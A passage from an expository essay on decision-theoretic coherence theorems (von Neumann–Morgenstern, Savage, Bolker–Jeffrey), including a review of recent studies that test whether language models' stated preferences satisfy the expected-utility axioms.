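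This construction uses every axiom. Completeness ensures that the agent can compare the gamble with the 40 dollars at every value of $p$. Without it, the agent might take the 40 dollars when $p$ is below 0.5, take the gamble when $p$ is above 0.7, and have no preference in between. This would be a preferential gap, because raising $p$ from 0.55 to 0.56 would improve the gamble and still leave the agent without a preference. No single number could then serve as the utility of 40 dollars. Transitivity let us compare $L$ with $M$ through a third gamble. Independence justified both the swap and the preference for better odds. Li calls independence the most controversial axiom, and the Allais example, a well-known pattern of human choices, violates it.

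Continuity ensures that the point of indifference exists. Consider an agent that always takes the lottery with the lower chance of death and looks at the average payout only to break ties. It prefers 100 dollars to nothing and nothing to death, but it would turn down any gamble for 100 dollars that carried any risk of death. Its preferences satisfy the other three axioms, yet no utility function fits them. Death would have to be infinitely bad, which would make a small risk of death as bad as a large one, but this agent prefers the smaller risk.

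Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. Independence holds because $Z$ adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out, and continuity holds because we can solve for $p$.

### Why only the scale and zero point are free

We chose the 0 and the 1, but the agent's preferences determined the 0.6. Let $v$ be any other function that represents the same preferences. Since the agent is indifferent between 40 dollars and the gamble,

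$$v(40) = 0.6\,v(100) + 0.4\,v(0).$$

If we set $v(0)$ at 10 and $v(100)$ at 60, then $v(40)$ has to be 40. The same reasoning applies to every outcome, so $v = au + b$ for some constants $a > 0$ and $b$, which is the same form as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Ratios of utility differences stay the same under any such conversion. Going from nothing to 40 dollars adds one and a half times as much utility as going from 40 to 100 dollars, whichever scale we use. Whether one outcome has twice the utility of another depends on where we put the zero. The theorem also provides no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's.

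Squaring the utilities would keep the three sums of money in the same order, at 0, 0.36 and 1, but would change the order of the lotteries. $L$ would have an expected utility of 0.18, less than the 0.25 of the weakened $M$, so we would wrongly predict that the agent takes $M$. Choices between sure outcomes can't reveal this mistake, which matters when researchers estimate utilities from them.

### Is it a coherence theorem?

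By itself, the theorem meets the broad definition but not the other two. An agent that breaks an axiom has no utility function, but this is a loss only if the agent ends up with less of what it wants as a result.

Arbital includes the theorem on its list, as the broad definition allows. But the entry applies the axioms to an agent's "choice function", so completeness seems to hold automatically, and gaps in the agent's preferences show up as violations of transitivity instead. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album might choose the egg over the album one day and the album over the egg plus a dollar the next, though she would always choose the egg plus a dollar over the egg. If those choices are her preferences, they form a cycle, and she still has no utility function.

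Wentworth's doubts are about the probabilities. He complained that people who have heard only of this theorem tend to think they understand the debate about coherence, and he noted that Yudkowsky's essay never mentions it. He is right that the theorem can't show that a capable agent must have probabilistic beliefs. But none of the three definitions requires a theorem to derive probabilities. If someone proved that every non-maximizer loses money in gambles with known odds, it would be strange to exclude that theorem because the odds were known. A better reason for doubt is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that non-maximizers waste resources. Still, one person who replied to Wentworth called it the best-understood coherence theorem and the one he most often saw people misuse in AI alignment, so at least some people use the label.

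Thornley denies that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem because it doesn't mention dominated strategies. This excludes it under the narrow definition but not the broad one. One could try to show, as Gustafsson does, that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a money pump. That penalty would come from the money-pump arguments, and the theorem would apply only once they had established all four axioms.

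### Testing language models against the axioms

Researchers have begun to test whether language models satisfy axioms of this kind. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In the version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Mazeika and colleagues report asking about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. By default they sampled about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

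They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies from answer to answer around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The predicted choice between $x$ and $y$ depends on the gap between their averages relative to their combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is one half when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as the average for $x$ rises further above the other. For the language model GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The fit was better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

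To test transitivity, they sampled triples of outcomes and looked for circular preferences. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models the rate was below 1%.

They also presented lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The discrepancy was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.87). This pattern also held, though less consistently, when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't cover that version because it takes the probabilities as given.

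The lottery result is harder to interpret than the one about circular preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use lotteries to determine the spacing between utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues infer it from how often a model changes its answer. A perfect expected utility maximizer that never changed its answer would reveal only the order of the outcomes. The fitted spacing could then be wrong, and the test could report a discrepancy even though the model violated no axiom. The trend is still evidence that larger models come closer to maximizing expected utility, but the test checks independence and continuity only jointly, and only if the frequency of changed answers is a good guide to spacing.

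A commenter on LessWrong also criticized the wording of the question. The prompt presents the options as observations about the state of the world, and the commenter argued that a model could reasonably compare them as pieces of news. Doctors save people from terminal illnesses every day, so hearing of one more case changes little, while an unexpected gift of 30 dollars is good news. The objection mainly concerns what the fitted utilities measure, since a ranking of news can be as transitive as any other.

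### The trouble with measuring completeness

Mazeika and colleagues use a model's decisiveness as a "proxy" for completeness. GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer to a question 90.3% of the time on average, against 58.7% for random answers. (Random answers score above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly.) But an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies completeness and could score no better than random. An agent with many preferential gaps might score well if it settled such choices by habit. To tell indifference from a gap, one has to improve an option slightly and see whether the agent now prefers it.

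One of the paper's examples comes close to doing this. When GPT-4o had to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered "A" in both orders of the options. It chose the money in both orders when the offer was 10,000 dollars, and the car when the offer was 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model is indifferent when it always answers "A", and they record this as an even split by averaging over the two orders. Averaging also made the utilities fit better across many models, which is good evidence that models answer this way when they have no preference.

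Answering "A" in both orders at 3,000 dollars doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent. If it switched to the money at 3,100 dollars, that would suggest indifference at 3,000, but if it still answered "A" in both orders, that would look like a preferential gap. The paper describes the model as lacking a strong opinion on "intermediate trade-offs", and if that covers a range of sums, completeness fails.

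Later work has not solved this problem. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), the completeness index is the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered, so a model that picks among them at random gets the maximum score. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers all four axioms, but its completeness questions include an instruction that the model must choose. For independence and continuity, the researchers instruct the model to maximize money, so a high score on those axioms may show only that the model follows instructions.

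### Follow-up studies

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. Each model made 900 choices between questions to answer, and circular preferences were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). Excluding models that strongly favored one position on the page changed the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. After the same exclusion, the correlation for tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, was weak (−0.25) and also not significant.

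Wang and colleagues still think the results for all 20 models are more representative, because intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent values. Mazeika and colleagues treat the same bias as indifference and remove it by averaging. A model that answers "A" whenever it has no preference could therefore look coherent by Mazeika and colleagues' method but incoherent by Wang and colleagues'.

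A model with a fixed ranking can still give an occasional odd answer, so some apparent cycles in its preferences are only noise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) allows for this without assuming a normal distribution. It counts a model as transitive if seven moral principles can be put in a single ranking such that, whenever $x$ ranks above $y$, the model sides with $x$ with probability at least $\lambda$, where $\lambda \geq 1/2$. An occasional cycle needn't count against such a model, but a model that sided with each principle in a cycle over the next with probability 60% would not be transitive.

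Two other studies suggest that a consistent ranking may not extend far beyond the questions that produced it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments about a person's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels. They found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this finding doesn't contradict the results about models' own choices. But it shows that a model can be unreliable about magnitudes, which expected utility needs as well as a ranking.

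Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the choice experiment with seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the same models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece won a competition. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred the pieces written for high-ranked outcomes over those written for low-ranked ones 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

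So the models could write better, but they did not do so to obtain outcomes they had chosen in the questionnaire. This is a reason to doubt that the fitted utilities guide the models' behavior in general, though it doesn't directly violate an axiom, since a model might not believe the prize is real or might see no connection between effort and winning. The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described the models' actions much better than their stated preferences did.

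### Coherent answers and exploitation

Wang and colleagues warn that unstable preferences could leave AI systems vulnerable to Dutch books. But neither they nor Mazeika and colleagues offered a model a sequence of trades to see whether it would lose anything, and testing the axioms can't replace that experiment.

An agent can satisfy all four axioms at each time and still be exploitable. Suppose it prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday, each time as part of a ranking that satisfies the axioms. A trader can charge it a dollar to swap B for A on Monday and another dollar to swap back on Tuesday. The axioms apply to a single set of preferences and don't restrict how those preferences change.

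Language models may have this weakness. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them or placed them in software logs. They also calculated from its choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but a co-author later said that letting models reason before answering brings such exchange rates much closer to one. A model could have a transitive ranking both with and without reasoning, and still pay to reverse its own trades when it switched from one to the other.

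Conversely, an agent can violate the axioms and still be hard to exploit. Thornley argues that an agent with preferential gaps can adopt a policy that protects it from every money pump that targets those gaps. Even the pizza eater with circular preferences could escape the simplest pump by looking ahead. If a model has a low rate of circular preferences, a trader would find few cycles to exploit, but testing whether the model would pay to go around one requires offering it the trades.

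## Savage's theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to gambles with given odds, but most decisions come without them. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. *On rereading Savage* (2021) credits this approach with justifying the personal probabilities from which Bayesian statisticians begin their analyses.

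### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's example, you are making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and you must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
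| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

The table's columns are *states*, descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant. The cells are *consequences*, which can be anything that matters to the agent. An *act* is a row, or more formally a function that assigns a consequence to each state. An *event* is a set of states. The agent has preferences between acts, and the table does not show how likely the egg is to be rotten.

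Savage also counts a plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and taking the family to a restaurant if it is rotten, as a single act. In the extreme case, an agent makes only one decision, which is to choose a policy for its whole life. Savage thought this ridiculous as practical advice but kept it as the ideal that smaller decisions approximate. His theorem therefore contains no series of offers that a trader could use to lead an agent step by step.

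### The seven postulates

Savage numbered his postulates P1 to P7. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* distinguished between axioms about how an agent should choose and axioms about how rich the world is. The last column shows which kind each postulate is.

| Postulate | In plain words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| P1, ordering | Preferences between acts are complete and transitive. | Rationality |
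| P2, sure-thing | If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are. | Rationality |
| P3, monotonicity | Learning that an event obtains doesn't change how the agent ranks consequences, unless it had treated the event as virtually impossible. | Rationality |
| P4, comparability | Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize. | Rationality |
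| P5, non-triviality | The agent prefers some consequence to some other. | Structure |
| P6, small events | Given a strict preference between two acts, one can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting any given consequence into either act on any one of them leaves the preference intact. | Structure |
| P7, infinite acts | If an act is no better than every possible consequence of a second act, it is no better than the second act, and likewise with "worse" for "better". | Rationality |

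Savage was less sure of completeness than the table suggests. He saw some temptation to let acts be incomparable, since people can feel undecided in a way that differs from indifference. He conjectured that this approach would be unproductive, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter. He also proposed the small-bonus test that later writers use to tell indifference from a preferential gap.

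Savage illustrates the idea behind P2 with a businessman who is wondering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle and used it informally to motivate both P2 and P3. Many later writers use the name for P2 alone.

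Whether someone's preferences satisfy P3 depends on how one describes the consequences. A shopper can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket for a picnic. She would choose the suit, but would choose the racket if she learned that the picnic will be far from water. If the consequences are owning the suit and owning the racket, she violates P3. Savage answered that the real consequences are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket, and that their ranking doesn't depend on where the picnic is.

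P6 requires the world to have infinitely many states. The LessWrong commenter thought it bizarre to say that the world *ought* to be like that, and concluded that a theorem that needs P6 can't justify a norm of rationality. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because one can add coin tosses to any decision problem. With enough tosses, each sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that changing an act's outcome on that sequence alone wouldn't reverse a given preference. If the agent's preferences in the enlarged problem maximize expected utility, so do its preferences among the original acts.

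Another structural requirement, not among the numbered postulates, is that every function from states to consequences counts as an act. The agent must therefore have preferences about acts no one could perform, such as one that yields an unspoiled six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten.

An agent can violate the structural postulates and still maximize expected utility. For example, if an agent is uncertain only about whether one egg is good, its world has just two states, and it will generally violate P6. Thornley summarizes the theorem by saying that an agent is representable as an expected utility maximizer if and only if it satisfies the axioms, but the "only if" holds for the rationality postulates and not for P5 and P6.

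### Probability from the placing of a prize

Savage determined what people believe from their choices rather than by asking them, because he considered a belief that affects only a person's answers irrelevant to a theory of decision. He imagined someone holding a brown egg and a white egg. We offer the person a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good, and promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that only the dollar is at stake. If the person picks the brown egg, then by definition they consider it more probable that the brown egg is good than that the white one is.

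P4 requires your choice to be the same if the prize is a penny, so this definition depends on the events and not on the size of the prize. P1 makes the resulting comparison of events complete and transitive. P2 makes it additive in the following sense. Suppose you would rather bet on B than on C, and D is an event that excludes both, so both bets lose if D occurs. If we change both bets so that they win if D occurs, P2 requires your preference to stay the same, so "B or D" must be more probable for you than "C or D".

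So far we have only a ranking of events. To get numbers, suppose the agent considers some coin fair. Three tosses have eight possible sequences, all equally probable for the agent. If it would rather bet on rain than on any five of the sequences, but would rather bet on any six of them than on rain, then its probability of rain lies between 5/8 and 6/8. Ten tosses have 1,024 sequences, and if the agent ranks rain between any 700 of them and any 701, the probability lies between 0.6836 and 0.6846. As the number of tosses grows, the interval narrows to a single number.

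Savage proved, without assuming a fair coin, that P6 and the other postulates make it possible to divide the states into any number of equally probable events, and that exactly one probability distribution then agrees with the agent's ranking. As *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) notes, this distribution is only finitely additive. The probabilities of exclusive events are sure to add up only when there are finitely many of them.

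### Utility from the probabilities

Once every event has a probability, acts become lotteries. If the egg is good with probability 0.9, breaking it into the bowl is a 0.9 chance of a six-egg omelet and a 0.1 chance of no omelet. Savage proved that the agent must be indifferent between any two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether an egg or a coin decides. He then showed that preferences over these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and he borrowed their proof that a utility function exists. For an act $f$ that yields consequence $f_i$ on event $B_i$,

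$$EU(f) = \sum_i P(B_i)\,u(f_i),$$

and the agent weakly prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high.

Suppose a six-egg omelet has utility 1, or 0.95 if there is also a saucer to wash, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash has utility 0.75, and no omelet has utility 0. If $p$ is the probability that the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl has expected utility $p$, and breaking it into the saucer has expected utility $0.95p + 0.75(1-p)$. The bowl is better only when $p$ is above 0.9375, so a cook with these utilities who uses the saucer reveals some doubt about the egg.

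P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Together with the other six postulates, it also implies that utility is bounded, so no sequence of prizes can increase in utility without limit. Savage reported in the second edition that he and Peter Fishburn had discovered this, to his surprise.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem sensible to many people but violate P2. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. You choose between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

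| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose I over II and IV over III. They know that bet I has a 1/3 chance of winning and bet IV a 2/3 chance, but the chances of the other two depend on the unknown proportion.

Bets I and II both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Change that shared consequence to 100 dollars, and they become bets III and IV. By P2, anyone who prefers I to II must therefore prefer III to IV. No choice of probabilities rescues the common pattern, since preferring I to II requires

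$$P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black}),$$

while preferring IV to III requires

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

which means that black is more probable than red. A different utility for money doesn't help either, because there are only two prizes and everyone prefers the larger.

Yet neither choice is dominated state by state. Bet I pays more than bet II if the ball is red and less if it is black, while bet IV pays less than bet III if the ball is red and more if it is black. If one draw settles both choices, the two chosen bets together pay 100 dollars whatever the color, as do the two rejected bets.

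### Dominance in the postulates and in the theorem

Wentworth links Savage's theorem to wasted resources, and Thornley denies that it has anything to do with dominated strategies. Each is partly wrong, because the theorem includes dominance in its postulates but doesn't show that an agent who violates them will follow a dominated strategy.

An agent that satisfies P1, P2 and P3 always respects statewise dominance. Suppose one bet on the urn pays 10 dollars on red, 20 on black and 30 on yellow, and another pays 15, 20 and 40. We can change the first bet into the second by raising one payment at a time. The agent prefers 15 dollars to 10, and by P3 it has the same preference when the ball is red. By P2 the payments on the other colors make no difference, so raising the payment on red from 10 to 15 improves the bet. Raising the payment on yellow improves it again, and by transitivity the agent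 prefers the second bet to the first. The agent can be indifferent only if the improvement is confined to an event it treats as virtually impossible. Savage proved this for any finite division of the states and connected it with Wald's notion of admissibility.

Wentworth needs the converse, that an agent that breaks the postulates will choose something dominated, and the urn provides a counterexample. Suppose an agent uses the maxmin rule, like Gilboa and Samuelson's fund manager, and considers every chance of black from 1/6 to 1/2. The chance of yellow then has the same range, since the two add up to 2/3. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the lowest expected utilities of bets I to IV are 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, so the agent makes the common choices. Yet it always prefers a bet to any other bet that it dominates. Every color has a chance of at least 1/6 under every probability the agent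 considers, so raising a bet's payoff on one color without lowering it on another raises the bet's lowest expected utility.

Suppose the agent holds bets II and III on the same draw, which together guarantee it 100 dollars. If it pays a trader a dollar to exchange II for I and another dollar to exchange III for IV, it is left with a guaranteed 98 dollars. It loses money this way only if it considers each exchange as though it held no other bets. In Savage's framework the whole portfolio is the act, and an agent that compares portfolios will see that 98 dollars is less than 100. Savage's theorem does not address sequential exploitation, so it leaves open whether a trader can do better by making the offers one after another. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter offered a 300-ball version of the urn as a counterexample to P2, and another doubted that any Dutch book argument could justify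 that postulate.

Savage's reply to people who violate his postulates appealed only to his own experience, not to losses they might suffer. He imagined someone who breaks the postulates because they go against his taste, and admitted, "I don't see how I could really controvert him". But when Savage noticed circular preferences in himself, he felt as uncomfortable as when he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs, and on reflection he found that at least one of the preferences wasn't really a preference.

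This defense works only for people who react as Savage did. By the time Shafer published *Savage Revisited* (1986), three decades of research had found that people often violate the postulates. Most theorists thought this irrelevant, since the postulates describe how one should choose. But Shafer argued that Savage's normative case itself relies on assumptions that the research had refuted. Ellsberg's bets are a hard case for Savage because a person can understand the conflict with P2, think it over and still prefer the bets with known odds.

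### Are these probabilities the agent's beliefs?

Savage derives a probability distribution that, combined with a utility function, reproduces the agent's choices. The agent might believe something else.

Savage found one way for this to happen. Suppose the prizes are sums in a currency that will buy twice as much if the government survives an election, and the agent thinks survival exactly as likely as defeat. It will stake any prize on survival, where the money is worth more. If we define belief by where the agent places its prize, we will conclude that it considers survival more probable. For an event $B$ and a prize whose real value $h$ varies with the state, the probability we infer is

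$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E[h \mid B]}{E[h]}.$$

If the value is 2 after survival and 1 after defeat, then $Q = 0.5 \times 2/1.5 = 2/3$, although the agent's own probability is 1/2. The agent's choices can still satisfy all seven postulates, so we can't detect the mistake from them. Savage thought this was very unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but he couldn't find a workable test to rule it out and called this a ground for caution.

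The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a more general problem in 2000. Take an agent whose choices fit a probability function $p$, and define $b(A) = 9p(A) + 1$. This function runs from 1 to 10 and isn't a probability, since for exclusive events $b(A \text{ or } B)$ equals $b(A) + b(B) - 1$. If we now suppose that the agent maximizes

$$\sum_i b(B_i)\,u(f_i) - \sum_i u(f_i),$$

we predict exactly the same choices, because this quantity is always nine times the expected utility. So the agent's preferences can't tell us whether its degrees of belief are probabilities that it combines in the usual way or other numbers that it combines differently.

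Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems can neither define degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rule that we should have probabilistic beliefs and maximize expected utility. An agent can be represented as following that rule without having the beliefs and desires that the representation assigns. The urn is also a problem for defining degrees of belief this way, because people who make the common choices have no probability for black in Savage's sense, though they plainly have some opinion about the urn.

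The best reply is to claim less for the theorem. Savage wrote that one should judge his concept of probability by what it contributes to decision theory, not by how well it captures ordinary usage. On this view Zynda's $b$ is no rival to $p$, since we can calculate each from the other and no choice depends on which we use. We prefer $p$ because its rules are simpler. This is a good answer for someone who wants to predict an agent's choices, provided the value of the prizes doesn't vary with the state. It doesn't support the claim that an agent's internal degrees of belief must obey the probability axioms, and anyone who cites Savage for that claim needs a further argument connecting beliefs with choices.

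### The theorem under the three definitions

Savage's theorem meets the broad definition easily, since it derives a probability distribution and a utility function from principles about preference.

The theorem as a whole doesn't meet the penalty definition, because the maxmin agent violates P2 and never prefers a dominated bet. A smaller result within the theorem comes closer to meeting it. Savage showed that, given P1 and P2, P3 is equivalent to respecting statewise dominance, so an agent that satisfies P1 and P2 but violates P3 is willing to choose a dominated act. Even this penalty depends on how the consequences are described. If they are described only as "suit" and "racket", a shopper who arranges to have the suit near water and the racket elsewhere has chosen a dominated act without making a mistake.

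The narrow definition excludes the theorem for the same reason as the penalty definition, and also because P1 assumes completeness.

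## The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

Savage's theory requires an agent to rank acts that nobody could perform. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this by treating acts, states and consequences as propositions in a single ranking. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for such rankings in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and interpreted it for Jeffrey's theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

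### Desirability

In this theory a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "It will rain" and "I will take my umbrella" are both propositions, so an agent can believe each to some degree and find each more or less desirable. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true.

Suppose $p$ can be true in several ways, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and exactly one of them obtains if $p$ is true. The desirability of $p$ is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each one is given $p$:

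$$Des(p) = \sum_i P(p_i \mid p)\,Des(p_i)$$

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, takes one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a swim with friends, and points out that the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown. Let a swim without cramp have desirability 10, cramp without drowning 0, and drowning −2,000. If one cramp in a hundred is fatal, a swim with cramp has desirability −20. If one swim in ten brings on cramp, the swim has desirability (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 7. Averaging over all three possibilities at once also gives 7, so the swim's desirability doesn't depend on how finely we divide the proposition. However long we kept dividing, we would never reach a consequence whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs. Broome considers this a strong but not conclusive objection to theories that need such consequences.

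Jeffrey's agent also keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what, whereas Savage's has to consider things like a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, recommends Jeffrey's framework for this reason, and because the agent can have beliefs about itself, including about what it will do.

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, explains that an agent that is certain it will perform one act gives every alternative a probability of zero, so the formula can't rank the alternatives against each other. Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its own acts while it is still deciding.

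### Bolker's axioms

In the table, $A \lor B$ means "A or B", and all the propositions in a row exclude one another.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Preferences between propositions are complete and transitive. | A single scale |
| Averaging | If $A \succ B$, then $A \succ A \lor B \succ B$. If $A \sim B$, then $A \lor B$ is indifferent to both. | Desirabilities that behave like averages |
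| Impartiality | Suppose $A \sim B$. If $A \lor C \sim B \lor C$ for one $C$ that is not indifferent to $A$, the same holds for every such $C$. | A test of equal probability |
| Continuity | If a proposition grows or shrinks gradually towards a limit, its place in the ranking doesn't jump. | A ranking that fits the real numbers |
| Atomless algebra | We can combine propositions with "not", "and" and "or", and can split every possible one into narrower possible ones. | Enough comparisons to construct the numbers |

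Averaging resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but requires much less. Independence applies to mixtures with any probabilities, while averaging uses the probabilities the propositions already have. An agent can therefore satisfy Bolker's axioms and violate Savage's sure-thing principle. Averaging also requires us to exclude propositions with probability zero. If $B$ had probability zero, "A or B" would be as desirable as $A$, even when the agent preferred $A$ to $B$.

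Impartiality is harder to motivate. Suppose a parcel contains a red scarf, a blue scarf, a book or some socks. You like the two scarves equally and would prefer the book. Give each scarf a desirability of 0 and the book 1, and let the probabilities be 0.2 for red, 0.3 for blue and 0.2 for the book. "Red scarf or book" then has a desirability of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and "blue scarf or book" has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. You would rather hear the first, because the red scarf is less probable and so lowers the average less. You would be indifferent only if the scarves were equally probable, so your indifference tests whether they are. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result when we replace the book with anything else you don't rank equally with the scarves.

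The explanation uses the desirability formula, which the axioms are supposed to justify. Jeffrey admitted this in a remark recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory: "The axiom is there because we need it." Broome thinks Savage's P4 has the same defect, because we assume expected utility when we explain why it is a good test of equal probability.

Bolker later described how the two axioms divide the work, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. For an agent that ranks propositions by desirability, define

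$$J(x, A) = x\,P(A) - P(A)\,Des(A).$$

This is zero exactly when $x$ equals the desirability of $A$. It increases with $x$, and if $A$ and $B$ exclude each other, its value for "A or B" is the sum of its values for $A$ and $B$. Any function with these properties produces a ranking that satisfies averaging. Conversely, Bolker proved that, given continuity, every ranking that satisfies averaging comes from such a function. But the function's graph against $x$ may be a curve, and then there may be no probabilities and desirabilities that produce the ranking. If the ranking also satisfies impartiality, the function can be chosen so that its graph is a straight line, as in the formula above.

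The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, there are a probability function and a desirability function, related by Jeffrey's formula, such that the agent prefers one proposition to another exactly when the first has the higher desirability.

### Many probabilities for one ranking

Savage's postulates determine a single probability function. Bolker's usually don't. Let $X$ and not-$X$ each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. The proposition "X or not-X", which is true whatever happens, then has desirability 0. Two other sets of numbers give the same ranking:

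| $P(X)$ | $Des(X)$ | $P(\text{not-}X)$ | $Des(\text{not-}X)$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | −2/3 | 0 |

The agent might think $X$ probable and mildly good, or improbable and very good. In every row, probability times desirability is 0.5 for $X$ and −0.5 for not-$X$.

This example only illustrates the transformation. With just three propositions to rank, many other numbers would also do, and Bolker's theorem requires an atomless algebra, which has infinitely many. But the same transformation works there. If we keep the desirability of the necessary proposition at 0, and ignore changes in the unit of desirability, the alternatives are

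$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\bigl(1 + c\,Des(A)\bigr), \qquad Des'(A) = \frac{Des(A)}{1 + c\,Des(A)},$$

for any number $c$ that keeps $1 + c\,Des(A)$ positive for every proposition. The second and third rows use $c = 0.5$ and $c = -0.5$. Bolker proved that there are no other alternatives.

If a proposition has desirability 0, its probability is the same in every version. That a coin lands heads might be such a proposition for someone with no stake in the outcome. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions is also fixed. Only the probabilities of things the agent hopes for or fears can vary, and even these are fixed if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because $c$ must then be 0.

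### What are the agent's probabilities?

We can't reject the rivals here for having less simple rules, as we could with Zynda's rival to Savage's probabilities, because they are all probability functions and all combine with desirabilities by Jeffrey's formula. Any two of them also differ on which of some propositions are more probable. Steele and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two probability functions on an algebra like this one must be identical if they order all propositions the same way.

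So if an agent's beliefs are whatever its preferences reveal, there may be no fact about whether it thinks $X$ more likely than not-$X$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. A commenter on the LessWrong post described the non-uniqueness more favorably, as a built-in form of imprecise probability.

Joyce thinks the trouble comes from trying to extract beliefs from preferences. His theorem starts with two rankings of propositions, one by how desirable they are and one by how likely the agent considers them, and adds axioms linking the two. The probabilities are then unique, and the desirabilities are unique apart from the zero point and the unit. Richard Bradley obtained a similar result in 1998 by adding "if … then" propositions to the algebra. Joyce's approach seems more natural for an agent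 whose beliefs we can observe in some other way, but it does not derive those beliefs from preferences alone, as Savage had hoped to.

### Why a penalty is hard to state

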